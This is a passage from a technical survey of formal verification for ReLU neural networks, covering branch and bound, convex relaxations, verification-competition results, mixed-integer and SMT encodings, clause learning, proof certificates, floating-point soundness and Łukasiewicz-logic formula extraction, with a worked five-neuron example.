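| no split | −0.9 to 0.9 | −0.5 | split h1 |
| h1 off | −0.9 to −0.4 | 0.1 | proved |
| h1 on | −0.4 to 0.9 | −0.21 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 on | −0.4 to 0.4 | 2 | proved |

With h1 off, x is at most −0.4. The pre-activation of h2 is then at least 4, so h2 is always on and no chord is left. With h1 on, h2 remains unstable, but its pre-activation range shrinks from [−2.5, 6.5] to [−2.5, 4]. The new chord is closer to the ReLU, and the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.21. Splitting h2 removes this last chord.

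The proof takes five bound computations and has three leaves (cases that need no further splitting), which together cover five activation regions. In two of the leaves, one second-layer neuron is still unstable, but both second-layer neurons raise the output, so the triangle's lower sides describe them well enough.

On this X, the min-max formula has three outer terms, one for each choice of τ in the first layer, and their minima are 0.1, 2 and 0.1, the same as the leaves'. Once the splits have fixed every neuron that needs a τ, each leaf's linear program is the corresponding outer term with the leaf's on/off conditions as extra constraints. So in a network with one hidden layer, it is enough to split the neurons with negative output weights. In any ReLU network, splitting all the unstable neurons makes N affine on each leaf, so the method is complete, but with k unstable neurons it may need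 2ᵏ leaves.

It often needs far fewer, because it stops wherever a relaxation is tight enough to prove the property. The first bound of −0.5 would have been enough to prove N(x) ≥ −1 on the same interval, but an exact formula would still contain all three outer terms.

Linear programs can include the on/off conditions directly. Linear bound propagation minimises over the whole box in its last step, so it needs another way to include them. If 5x + 2 ≤ 0 on a branch, then adding β(5x + 2) to a lower bound, for any β ≥ 0, can only reduce it there, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN adds terms of this kind and chooses β together with α. It can also use cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that can link several neurons. The method runs fast on graphics processors (GPUs) because they can compute bounds for many branches at once.

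A verifier can split the input set instead of the neurons. In the example, cutting X at 0 gives a bound of −0.08 on each half, and cutting the halves again at −0.45 and 0.45 completes the proof. The full proof takes seven bound computations and has four leaves. PyRAT, another competition tool, splits the inputs for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks.

### How far can better relaxations go?

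The triangle relaxation can give a loose bound even for a function as simple as max(x1, x2). A network can compute this function as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and its largest value on the square [0, 1]² is 1. The relaxation allows ReLU(x1 − x2) to be as large as 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5, reached at x1 = x2 = 1.

Using another network for the same function wouldn't solve the problem. *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks Under Convex Relaxation* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a theorem by Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs on this square gets exact bounds from single-neuron relaxations such as the triangle. The exact formula, max(x1, x2), does give the exact upper bound, because x1 and x2 each have a largest value of 1 on the square, so the largest value of their maximum is also 1.

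The theorem covers relaxations that describe a ReLU only in terms of its own pre-activation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also relax one neuron at a time, but in terms of the neuron's separate inputs. For ReLU(x1 − x2) on the square, their inequalities include

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Adding x2 to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. A neuron may need exponentially many such inequalities, but a linear-time algorithm can find one that a given point violates, so the verifier can add inequalities only as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that even their fast propagation method verified more than the full triangle relaxation did.

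Relaxing several neurons together is another option. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, call their version k-ReLU, where k is the number of neurons in a group. In their example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the aim is to prove

ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 4

The triangle gives an upper bound of 5, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. There x1 + x2 = 0, so the first ReLU is zero, but its chord allows a value of 1. Treating the two neurons as a pair adds the inequality

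ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 + x1

At the same input, the second ReLU is 2, so the new inequality forces the first down to 0. The upper bound over the whole square becomes 4, which is the true maximum.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. They measured the volume of the box that contains all the possible outputs for one set of slightly altered images:

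| Neurons relaxed together | Volume of the output box |
|---|---|
| 1 (triangle) | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 5.1 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁵ |

The improvement is smaller than the volumes suggest. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so relaxing neurons in pairs shortens a typical side by a factor of about five. That is still a large gain for a verifier that has to compare outputs. The computation grows quickly with group size, because a group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, and finding the smallest convex set that contains them all can take exponential time. For groups of more than three, Singh and colleagues combine relaxations of smaller groups.

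Even relaxing a whole layer at once doesn't always give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues claim that it does, but they assume in their proof that a ReLU layer turns every convex polyhedron into another convex polyhedron. The segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) is a counterexample, because applying ReLU to both coordinates turns it into an L-shape with one arm along each axis. The smallest convex set around this shape contains (0.5, 0.5), but every actual output has at least one zero coordinate. If the next layer computes the smaller of the two coordinates, the true result is always 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5. An exact method then has to split a neuron or use constraints that span several layers.

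### Results from the verification competition

The annual competition shows how well these methods work in practice. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues ran the tools on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT settled 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

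In 2025 the main track had 16 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first with 2,575 settled queries, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. According to the reports for both years, the best tools use linear bound propagation on GPUs, combined with branch and bound.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Inputs | Average time limit per query | Settled |
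|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| random 3-SAT problems | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 600 s | 32 of 32 |
| photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
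| photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The queries for VGG-16, the largest network, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, and a small enough change leaves most neurons stable. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify, so their results understate how often bounds succeed on ordinary images. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all the 3-SAT networks, which have up to 100 variables, so random instances of this size are evidently much easier than the worst cases behind the hardness results.

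The lattice networks are a subset of those from the Fast BATLLNN experiments, in which α,β-CROWN settled fewer than two thirds of the queries. In 2026 it settled all 32 queries, with about twice as much time for each. The queries differ from the earlier ones, so the figures don't measure its progress exactly, but general verifiers can now handle at least some networks that once seemed to need a specialised tool.

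SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the competition, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting any neurons. The safeNLP networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons, so the derivation above applies to them directly. SuperSimple proved 161 properties of these networks, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 418. For many of the other 257, the chords were probably too loose. By contrast, in a malware-detection benchmark with networks of up to 1.5 million weights, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so branching hardly mattered.

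Some queries remain hard even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 robustness queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 5% of the queries overall and on 14% for the worst network. The competition included 60 queries from this test, selected to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

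A verifier's count of settled queries can include incorrect proofs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may use a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had already removed most images with counterexamples that were easy to find.

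### Cost and reuse

The exact formula and branch and bound can both settle every query in principle, so the formula's remaining advantage is that it can be reused across queries. A branch-and-bound verifier does only as much work as one query needs, but most of its results apply only to that query.

The five-neuron proof also covers every subset of [−0.9, 0.9], because a lower bound on a set holds on all its parts. On a larger set the ranges change, so the verifier has to recompute the chords and bounds, but it can try the same splits again. On [−1, 1] the same three leaves work, with lower bounds of 0, 0 and 2. On a set that extends below x = −10, h0 also becomes unstable.

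A reusable formula is more likely to save time for a controller with two or three inputs that has to pass thousands of separate checks than for the safeNLP benchmark. safeNLP has 1,080 queries about only two small networks, but α,β-CROWN settled them all within a combined time limit of six hours. A formula would have to take less time than that to build and evaluate. With 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the upper limit on the number of regions is about 2 × 10²⁹. The queries may touch only a tiny fraction of them, but the region walk for barrier certificates already became slow with six inputs and 24 neurons.

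## How do solvers reason about activation states without writing the formula out?

A solver can treat the activation state as an unknown and search for it together with the input. Each hidden neuron gets a Boolean variable, and each value of the variable brings its own linear constraints. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output y, they are:

- on: z ≥ 0 and y = z
- off: z ≤ 0 and y = 0

Both options allow z = 0, where they give the same output. The solver adds the equations of the affine layers, the inequalities for X and the condition that x is a counterexample. The property holds exactly when no values satisfy all these constraints. Linear programs can't express the strict condition N(x) < 0, so many solvers look for N(x) ≤ 0 instead, or for N(x) below a small negative number.

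This description is about the same size as the network, because a neuron such as h0 needs only one Boolean, however many paths use it. S neurons need S Booleans instead of up to 4^S pairs of states, but the solver has to search through the Booleans' values.

The example is again the five-neuron network on X = [−0.9, 0.9]. Its minimum there is 0.1, so no input in X has N(x) ≤ 0. Since h0 is always on in X, the search involves four Booleans and sixteen candidate states.

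### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable δ that is 0 or 1 can encode the ReLU:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the second line forces y to be 0, so y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. When δ = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z. For h1 the limits are −2.5 and 6.5, and the last two constraints are h1 ≤ 6.5δ and h1 ≤ 5x + 2 + 2.5(1 − δ).

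Gokavarapu proves that this encoding is exact as long as l and u are valid. Limits that are too narrow exclude inputs that belong to X. Suppose someone extends X to [−0.9, 1.2] but keeps 6.5 as the upper limit for h1. Then 5x + 2 can't exceed 6.5, so x can't exceed 0.9. This excludes the counterexamples between 1 and 1.2, and the solver wrongly reports that the property holds.

Limits that are too wide are safe but slow the search. The solver starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. Gokavarapu also proves that this gives exactly the triangle relaxation, so the first bound for the five-neuron network is −0.5, as before. With limits of −10 and 10 for h1 and h2, the bound would be −4. The solver then fixes one δ at a time, which is branch and bound on the neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks, with limits that α-CROWN has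 already tightened.

Inequalities that treat a neuron's inputs separately can tighten this relaxation. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues report in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that adding a few rounds of these inequalities shortened some verification runs on handwritten digits by orders of magnitude. Another encoding gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs and is as tight as a convex relaxation of one neuron can be. But a layer of 256 neurons that follows another layer of 256 then needs 65,792 continuous variables instead of 256.

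Mixed-integer programming is convenient because general-purpose solvers already exist. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied it to networks that classify the operating points of an electricity grid as safe or unsafe. Their program minimises the margin between the "safe" and "unsafe" scores near a given point. They assume the solver runs until the best solution it has found matches its proven lower bound. If it stops earlier, only the lower bound can serve as a proof.

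### From Reluplex to Marabou

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) separates the Boolean variables from the arithmetic. A SAT solver, a program for Boolean formulas, chooses which neurons are on or off. A second program checks whether the corresponding linear constraints have a solution. This encoding doesn't need the limits l and u. Gokavarapu proves that whenever valid limits are available, the SMT encoding gives the same answer as the mixed-integer program.

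According to Wu and colleagues, early attempts passed the whole problem to general-purpose SMT solvers and could handle networks with only tens of neurons. Two specialised solvers from 2017, Reluplex and Planet, raised this limit to hundreds.

Reluplex postpones the on/off choices because many of them may not matter. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints and then checks the ReLUs. For the five-neuron network, such values might be x = 0 and h1 = h2 = 3.25, which would give N = −0.5. But h1 and h2 should both be 2 at x = 0. Reluplex repairs one such error at a time by changing the neuron's input or output, then restores the linear constraints. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing it repeatedly, 20 times in the original version.

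Marabou, its successor, can also divide a query among many processors. If a part exceeds its time limit, Marabou splits it again and gives the new parts more time. Wu and colleagues prefer to split neurons whose range is nearly symmetric around zero, because the two cases are more likely to be equally hard. They measure symmetry by (l + u)/(u − l), which is about 0.44 for both h1 and h2. They also favour neurons in early layers, because fixing one narrows the ranges of many later neurons.

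### Learning a clause from a conflict

Plain case splitting can reach the same contradiction in many branches. SAT solvers avoid this by recording a clause, an OR of simple statements, at least one of which must be true in every solution.

Suppose a solver has set g1 to on, h1 to off and h2 to off. The last two choices require

5x + 2 ≤ 0 and 2 − 5x ≤ 0

Adding the inequalities gives 4 ≤ 0, so no input satisfies both. The choice for g1 plays no part in the contradiction, and the solver learns the clause

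**h1 is on OR h2 is on**

This clause removes four of the sixteen candidate states. If it also mentioned g1, it would remove only two. A clause about k neurons removes a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all lists of 0s and 1s, so the solver can rule out more states by including only the choices that caused the conflict. Whenever the solver later sets h1 to off, it can use the clause to set h2 to on without any arithmetic.

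In this small network, computing ranges after setting h1 to off would have given the same result. A clause saves more work when the conflict took a long calculation to find. A mixed-integer solver could add the clause as the constraint δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1, where δ1 and δ2 are the binary variables for h1 and h2. But this wouldn't improve the first bound of −0.5, because the relaxed solution already sets both variables to 0.5, which satisfies the constraint.

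Other clauses depend on the query. If h2 is off, then N(x) is at least −4 + g2 = 1 − x, which is at least 0.1 on X. So a counterexample would need h2 to be on. Similarly, if h1 is off, N(x) is at least x + 1, which is again at least 0.1. With both on, N(x) is at least −4 + g1 + g2 = 2. The solver has now learned three clauses:

- h1 is on
- h2 is on
- h1 is off OR h2 is off

They contradict each other, so there is no counterexample, and the solver never had to split g1 or g2. "h2 is on" holds only for possible counterexamples, since h2 is off for x ≥ 0.4.

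### Reusing clauses

A solver can reuse clauses from one query in the next, which it can't do with most bounds from branch and bound. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that a clause remains valid if the new query has the same network and its sets of inputs and forbidden outputs are contained in the old ones, because making constraints stricter can't remove a contradiction. Even a query that ends with a counterexample can produce clauses that are useful in later queries.

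Reusing a clause on a wider input range can be unsound. On [−1.2, 1.2], the clause "h1 is on" would exclude the counterexample x = −1.2, where h1 is off and N(x) = −0.2. The clause "h1 is on OR h2 is on" would still be correct because the contradiction behind it depends only on the network's weights and biases.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. It passes the old clauses to a SAT solver, which can rule out a branch or fix further neurons. They tested it on finding the largest safe change to an input, splitting the input set into smaller parts, and finding a smallest set of input features that guarantees a prediction. The largest speedup was 1.9 times, a modest gain compared with having an exact formula, which needs no new search.

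### NeuralSAT and PICID

*DeepCDCL* (2024), which describes another clause-learning verifier, says that clause learning had not suited neural networks well. One reason is that detecting each conflict takes numerical work. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, address this with NeuralSAT, which detects conflicts by computing bounds. It also restarts its search from time to time, keeping the clauses it has learned. Kaulen and colleagues say that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. In the annual competition's main track, NeuralSAT settled the second-largest number of queries in 2025 and came fourth in 2026.

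A clause that lists every choice made so far is easy to write but rules out few activation states. Planet shortened its clauses by running a linear-program solver repeatedly. PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, derives the clause from the proof of the contradiction instead. When Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID traces which constraints contributed to it and puts only the relevant on/off choices into the clause. On the queries that both could settle, PICID proved properties 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou on average.

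### What a proof of unsatisfiability contains

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If a solver reports that none exists, the user has to trust a large program unless it also supplies a proof.

Such a proof is usually a tree. The root is the original query, and each branching point splits one neuron into its on and off cases. At every leaf, the remaining linear inequalities have no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees a simple certificate of this, a set of non-negative multipliers that combine the inequalities into an impossible statement such as 0.1 ≤ 0.

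The proof for the five-neuron network splits h1 and then h2, so it has three leaves. Let p and q be the outputs of g1 and g2, so that N = −4 + p + q. The certificate for the leaf with h2 off is:

| Constraint | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −4 + p + q ≤ 0 | the query asks for N(x) ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −p ≤ 0 | a ReLU is never negative | 1 |
| 5 − x − h2 − q ≤ 0 | q is at least g2 | 1 |
| h2 ≤ 0 | h2 is off | 1 |
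| x − 0.9 ≤ 0 | x is in X | 1 |

All the variables cancel in the sum, which leaves 0.1 ≤ 0. The multipliers don't have to be 1. If the last constraint were 10x − 9 ≤ 0, its multiplier would be 0.1.

Only one row comes from an on/off choice, so the certificate also proves the clause "h2 is on", even though the solver had set h1 to on before reaching this leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves the general rule that any counterexample must violate at least one of the choices a certificate uses.

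The third row relies on h0 = x + 10, so the proof must also show that h0 is always on in X. The proof can store this fact once, at the top of the tree, and use it at every leaf. Isac and colleagues call such facts bound-tightening lemmas.

To check the whole proof, a program goes through the tree, confirms that every split covers both cases, then verifies the lemmas and adds up the constraints at each leaf. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced such proofs for Marabou, notes that this requires no division. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker is simple enough to prove correct, whereas an optimised verifier usually is not. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes such a checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving them correct.

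### Exact certificates with rational numbers

A solver can search with rounded numbers and still produce an exact proof. Gokavarapu requires the multipliers to be ratios of whole numbers, so a checker can do every calculation without rounding. If the solver's approximate multipliers don't cancel the variables exactly, the checker rejects them.

He also proves that each contradictory leaf has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, where d is the number of variables. The leaf above has five variables (x, h1, h2, p and q), so six non-zero multipliers are enough, however many constraints the solver has collected. d grows with the size of the network because every neuron adds variables.

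A second type of certificate proves an inequality directly. Gokavarapu's example is

N(x1, x2) = 1/2 − ReLU(x1 − 3/4) − ReLU(x2 − 3/4)

on the square [0, 1]². Its minimum is exactly 0, at x1 = x2 = 1. The chord for each ReLU is x_i/4. Adding the two chord inequalities to 1/4 times each of x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 shows that the ReLUs sum to at most 1/2, so N ≥ 0 without any splits. The first type of certificate can't handle the strict condition N < 0. Gokavarapu therefore uses it only for a stronger violation, N ≤ −1/12, which would leave a small gap in the proof.

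### Proof sizes and checking times

The whole proof can be long even when the certificate at each leaf is short. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof's size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Because the query is coNP-complete, if every true property had a proof of polynomial size, then NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

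Many proofs also contain unused lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes them by working backwards from each leaf of the proof tree, keeping only the lemmas that the leaf's certificate needs and the lemmas those depend on. The best method in the paper made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

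PICID uses a version of this method and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker called Carcara can read. These are the results for 180 queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each:

| Solver | Properties proved | Average proving time | Average checking time | Proofs that passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 82 | 522 s | 395 s | 82 |
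| PICID | 95 | 226 s | 114 s | 94 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 110 | 128 s | 288 s | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 49 s | 731 s | 58 |

The averages cover only the queries that all the solvers settled. NeuralSAT verified the most properties, but it produced no proof for 55 of them, and checking ran out of time or memory for another 22. Its proofs leave out more detail, so its checker has to solve mixed-integer programs again using rounded numbers, whereas Carcara uses exact arithmetic. Running PICID in parallel made its proofs slower to check, perhaps because the parallel searches don't share clauses and may repeat each other's work.

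On the safeNLP benchmark, PICID proved 263 properties with 16 cores and a 30-minute limit per query. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 418 on a GPU, with an average limit of 20 seconds. Detailed proofs therefore still take a lot of computation. PICID's proofs also don't cover its preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins.

Even so, the proofs revealed errors. Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs for cersyve, a benchmark of control networks. In another case, PICID reported that a property held although Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID's proof had gaps at the steps where its own numerical check had failed, which indicated where the mistake might be.

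### The floating-point gap

Computers normally store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. This rounding affects verification in two places, and a checked proof fixes only one of them.

A rounding error inside the verifier can make it discard a branch that contains a counterexample. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) efficiently found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound through such errors. Exact proof checking can catch these mistakes, as it did for PICID.

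The second is the deployed network, which also rounds, so even a perfect proof about N in real arithmetic doesn't establish what a particular computer will output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example of how the order of operations can change a result. In double precision, a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right with downward rounding, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1.

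Neural networks add up long lists of products, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and software. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can even vary between runs on the same system, because processors schedule parallel work differently. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different functions, and a proof for one may not hold for another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and processor type to make their counterexample checks reproducible.

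One remedy is to prove a margin. If the computed output always stays within e of N(x), then N(x) ≥ e on X guarantees that the computed output is non-negative. The five-neuron network tolerates any error up to 0.1 on [−0.9, 0.9], but none on [−1, 1]. Showing that e is valid requires a separate proof covering every input in X and every order of operations the deployed system might use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the floating-point problem for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the output can change as the input changes.

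Another remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general software verifiers on 912 queries. In its best setting, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but also 69 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in its basic setting, but answered only 162 queries and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

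## Can a network be read or built as a logical formula from the start?

The verifiers described so far use linear inequalities to reason about a trained ReLU network, but logic can also be used earlier. Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1, can express what a ReLU network computes, including the additions that AND and OR gates can't represent. Another option is to train a network with only Boolean values inside it, so that every neuron is a logic gate or a small circuit of gates.

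### Łukasiewicz logic

In this logic 0 means false, 1 means true, and the numbers in between are degrees of truth. These are the main connectives:

| Connective | Value | Written with a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x | 1 − x | – |
| x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
| x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − ReLU(x − y) |

The operation ⊕ is addition capped at 1, and ⊙ is the part of x + y that exceeds 1. For x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, x ⊕ y = 1 and x ⊙ y = 0.3. When x and y are each 0 or 1, ⊕ is OR and ⊙ is AND. The implication x → y equals 1 exactly when x ≤ y. The maximum, written x ∨ y, is ¬(¬x ⊕ y) ⊕ y, and the minimum, written x ∧ y, has a similar formula, so the logic also contains the operations of the max-min formula.

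McNaughton's theorem, from 1951, establishes that one of these formulas can express a function from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] if and only if the function is continuous and consists of finitely many affine pieces with integer coefficients and constants. The restriction to integers is needed partly because every connective returns 0 or 1 when its inputs are 0 or 1, so no formula can compute x/2, which is 1/2 at x = 1.

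The five-neuron network fits the theorem after some rescaling. Let x range over [−2, 2] and set u = (x + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1. The output also has to stay between 0 and 1. Write clip(z) for min(1, max(0, z)). Clipping N itself would turn every negative output into 0, but clip(N + 1) equals 1 exactly when N ≥ 0. Its formula is

(u ⊕ u ⊕ u ⊕ u) ∧ (¬u ⊕ ¬u ⊕ ¬u ⊕ ¬u)

The first bracket is min(1, x + 2) and the second is min(1, 2 − x), so each corresponds to one of the two earlier atoms. At x = −1.2 the formula has the value 0.8, because N(−1.2) = −0.2. The formula's value therefore shows the size of a violation, up to 1, while an atom shows only whether a violation exists.

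The standard query now asks whether a formula has the value 1 for all inputs in the box. Logicians call such a formula valid.

### Extracting a formula from the weights

Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, describe an algorithm for any ReLU network with integer weights and biases that maps [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1]:

1. Replace each ReLU with clipped neurons. Since the inputs lie between 0 and 1, every pre-activation z has an upper limit, and ReLU(z) = clip(z) + clip(z − 1) + clip(z − 2) + …, with enough terms to reach that limit. For z = 2.4 the terms are 1, 1 and 0.4.
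2. Find a formula for each clipped neuron by removing one unit of weight at a time.
3. Substitute the formulas of one layer into those of the next.

The rule for step 2 is

clip(g + x) = (clip(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(g + 1)

where x is an input and g is the rest of the pre-activation. To see why it holds, consider the possible values of g:

- If g ≥ 0, then clip(g + 1) is 1 and has no effect. The first bracket is min(1, g + x), which is the correct result.
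- If −1 ≤ g ≤ 0, then clip(g) is 0. The right-hand side becomes x ⊙ (g + 1) = max(0, g + x), which is again correct.
- If g < −1, both sides are 0.

Zhang and Bölcskei apply the rule to the neuron clip(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). Removing x1 leaves g = x3 − x2 − 1, which is never positive, so clip(g) = 0 and the neuron equals x1 ⊙ clip(x3 − x2). Removing x3 in the same way leaves g = −x2, so clip(x3 − x2) = x3 ⊙ ¬x2. The result is

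x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2)

For inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the neuron and the formula both output 0.5. Read as Boolean logic, the formula means "x1 and x3 but not x2".

Each use of the rule produces two smaller neurons, so formulas can grow quickly. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, its formula has at most 2^m − 1 variable occurrences. Here m is 3, so the limit is 7, and the simplified formula has 3.

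The formula's length also depends on which network computes the function. The tent-shaped function t from the discussion of formula size has the formula (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), which contains x four times. Feeding t into itself replaces each x with the whole formula, so s copies in a row give a formula of length 4^s. The ten copies that used 20 neurons therefore give a length of about a million. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same function, but its formula grows like 2 to the power 2^(s+1), because its weights and its number of neurons both double each time s increases by one.

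Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas, built a deep network from each one, and then extracted a formula from each network. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals, which is good evidence that extraction preserves structure already present in a network's layers. However, these networks were built from short formulas, so the experiments don't indicate how long the formula of a trained network would be.

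### Fractions, real numbers and unbounded values

Trained networks rarely have integer weights. For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add division by whole numbers to the logic. If s is a common denominator of a neuron's weights and bias, they split the neuron into s neurons with integer weights and add up 1/s times each one's output. The average of two inputs, for example, becomes

½(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊕ ½(x1 ⊙ x2)

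For 0.8 and 0.6, the two parts are 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. With weights to two decimal places, s can be 100, and all 100 new neurons then have weights 100 times larger than the original ones, so the length limit of 2^m − 1 is of little use.

Real weights require multiplication by any constant between 0 and 1. The rule from step 2 still works if it removes a fraction of a weight instead of a whole unit. For instance, the neuron clip(x1/√2 − 2·x2) becomes (x1/√2) ⊙ ¬(x2 ⊕ x2), without splitting into copies.

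All these networks have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026), allow any real values by scaling an interval [−k, k] to [0, 1]. They show that plain Łukasiewicz logic can't express x + y or ReLU(x) under this scaling, because zero becomes 1/2. For example, the inputs k and −k scale to 1 and 0, and their sum scales to 1/2, but a plain formula can return only 0 or 1 when every input is 0 or 1. Adding a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1 solves this problem and gives Rational Pavelka logic, which matches ReLU networks with rational weights up to scaling.

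### Short formulas and what they can prove

Formulas become long partly because step 3 copies a neuron's formula into every place that uses its output. Preto and Finger avoid this in their 2026 paper by giving each neuron's output its own variable, with extra conditions that fix the variable's value. They prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the representation it produces has polynomial size.

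The conditions can also express fractions in the plain logic. To represent 1/3, we take a variable c and require c to equal ¬(c ⊕ c). This gives c = 1 − 2c, so c = 1/3. To represent x/3, we take a variable z and require z ⊕ z ⊕ z to equal x and z to be at most c. Without the second requirement, x = 1 would allow every z from 1/3 to 1, because ⊕ caps sums at 1.

Splitting a neuron whose pre-activation can reach a billion would take about a billion clipped neurons, although the number itself can be written in only 30 binary digits. Preto and Finger avoid adding neurons by dividing the pre-activation by its largest possible value, M, and multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by M. In their example, ReLU(4/3·x1 − x2) has M = 4/3, so it becomes clip(x1 − 3/4·x2) and its outgoing weight rises from 1 to 4/3.

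Proving a property means showing that no values satisfy all the conditions and violate the requirement, as in the constraint systems that solvers search. This is at least as hard as verifying the network, because translating the network into a formula takes only polynomial time.

According to Preto and Finger, earlier work has shown that proofs of robustness and reachability (whether the output can take certain values) are feasible in this logic for some networks. The networks in their 2025 conversion experiments were small, although those experiments used the older method, which lists regions. Among the networks with 50 hidden neurons, those with five layers of ten produced up to 1,852 regions, and those with ten layers of five produced up to 228. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons. The region counts measure only the conversion, which must finish before any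 proof can begin.

The 2026 method did much better than the region-based one on random networks, so conversion may no longer be the main obstacle. But the implementation stores weights as rounded numbers and approximates them by fractions of limited size, so a proof would also need an error bound.

### Rewriting one network into another

Two networks can have different layers and weights and still compute the same function. For example,

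ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

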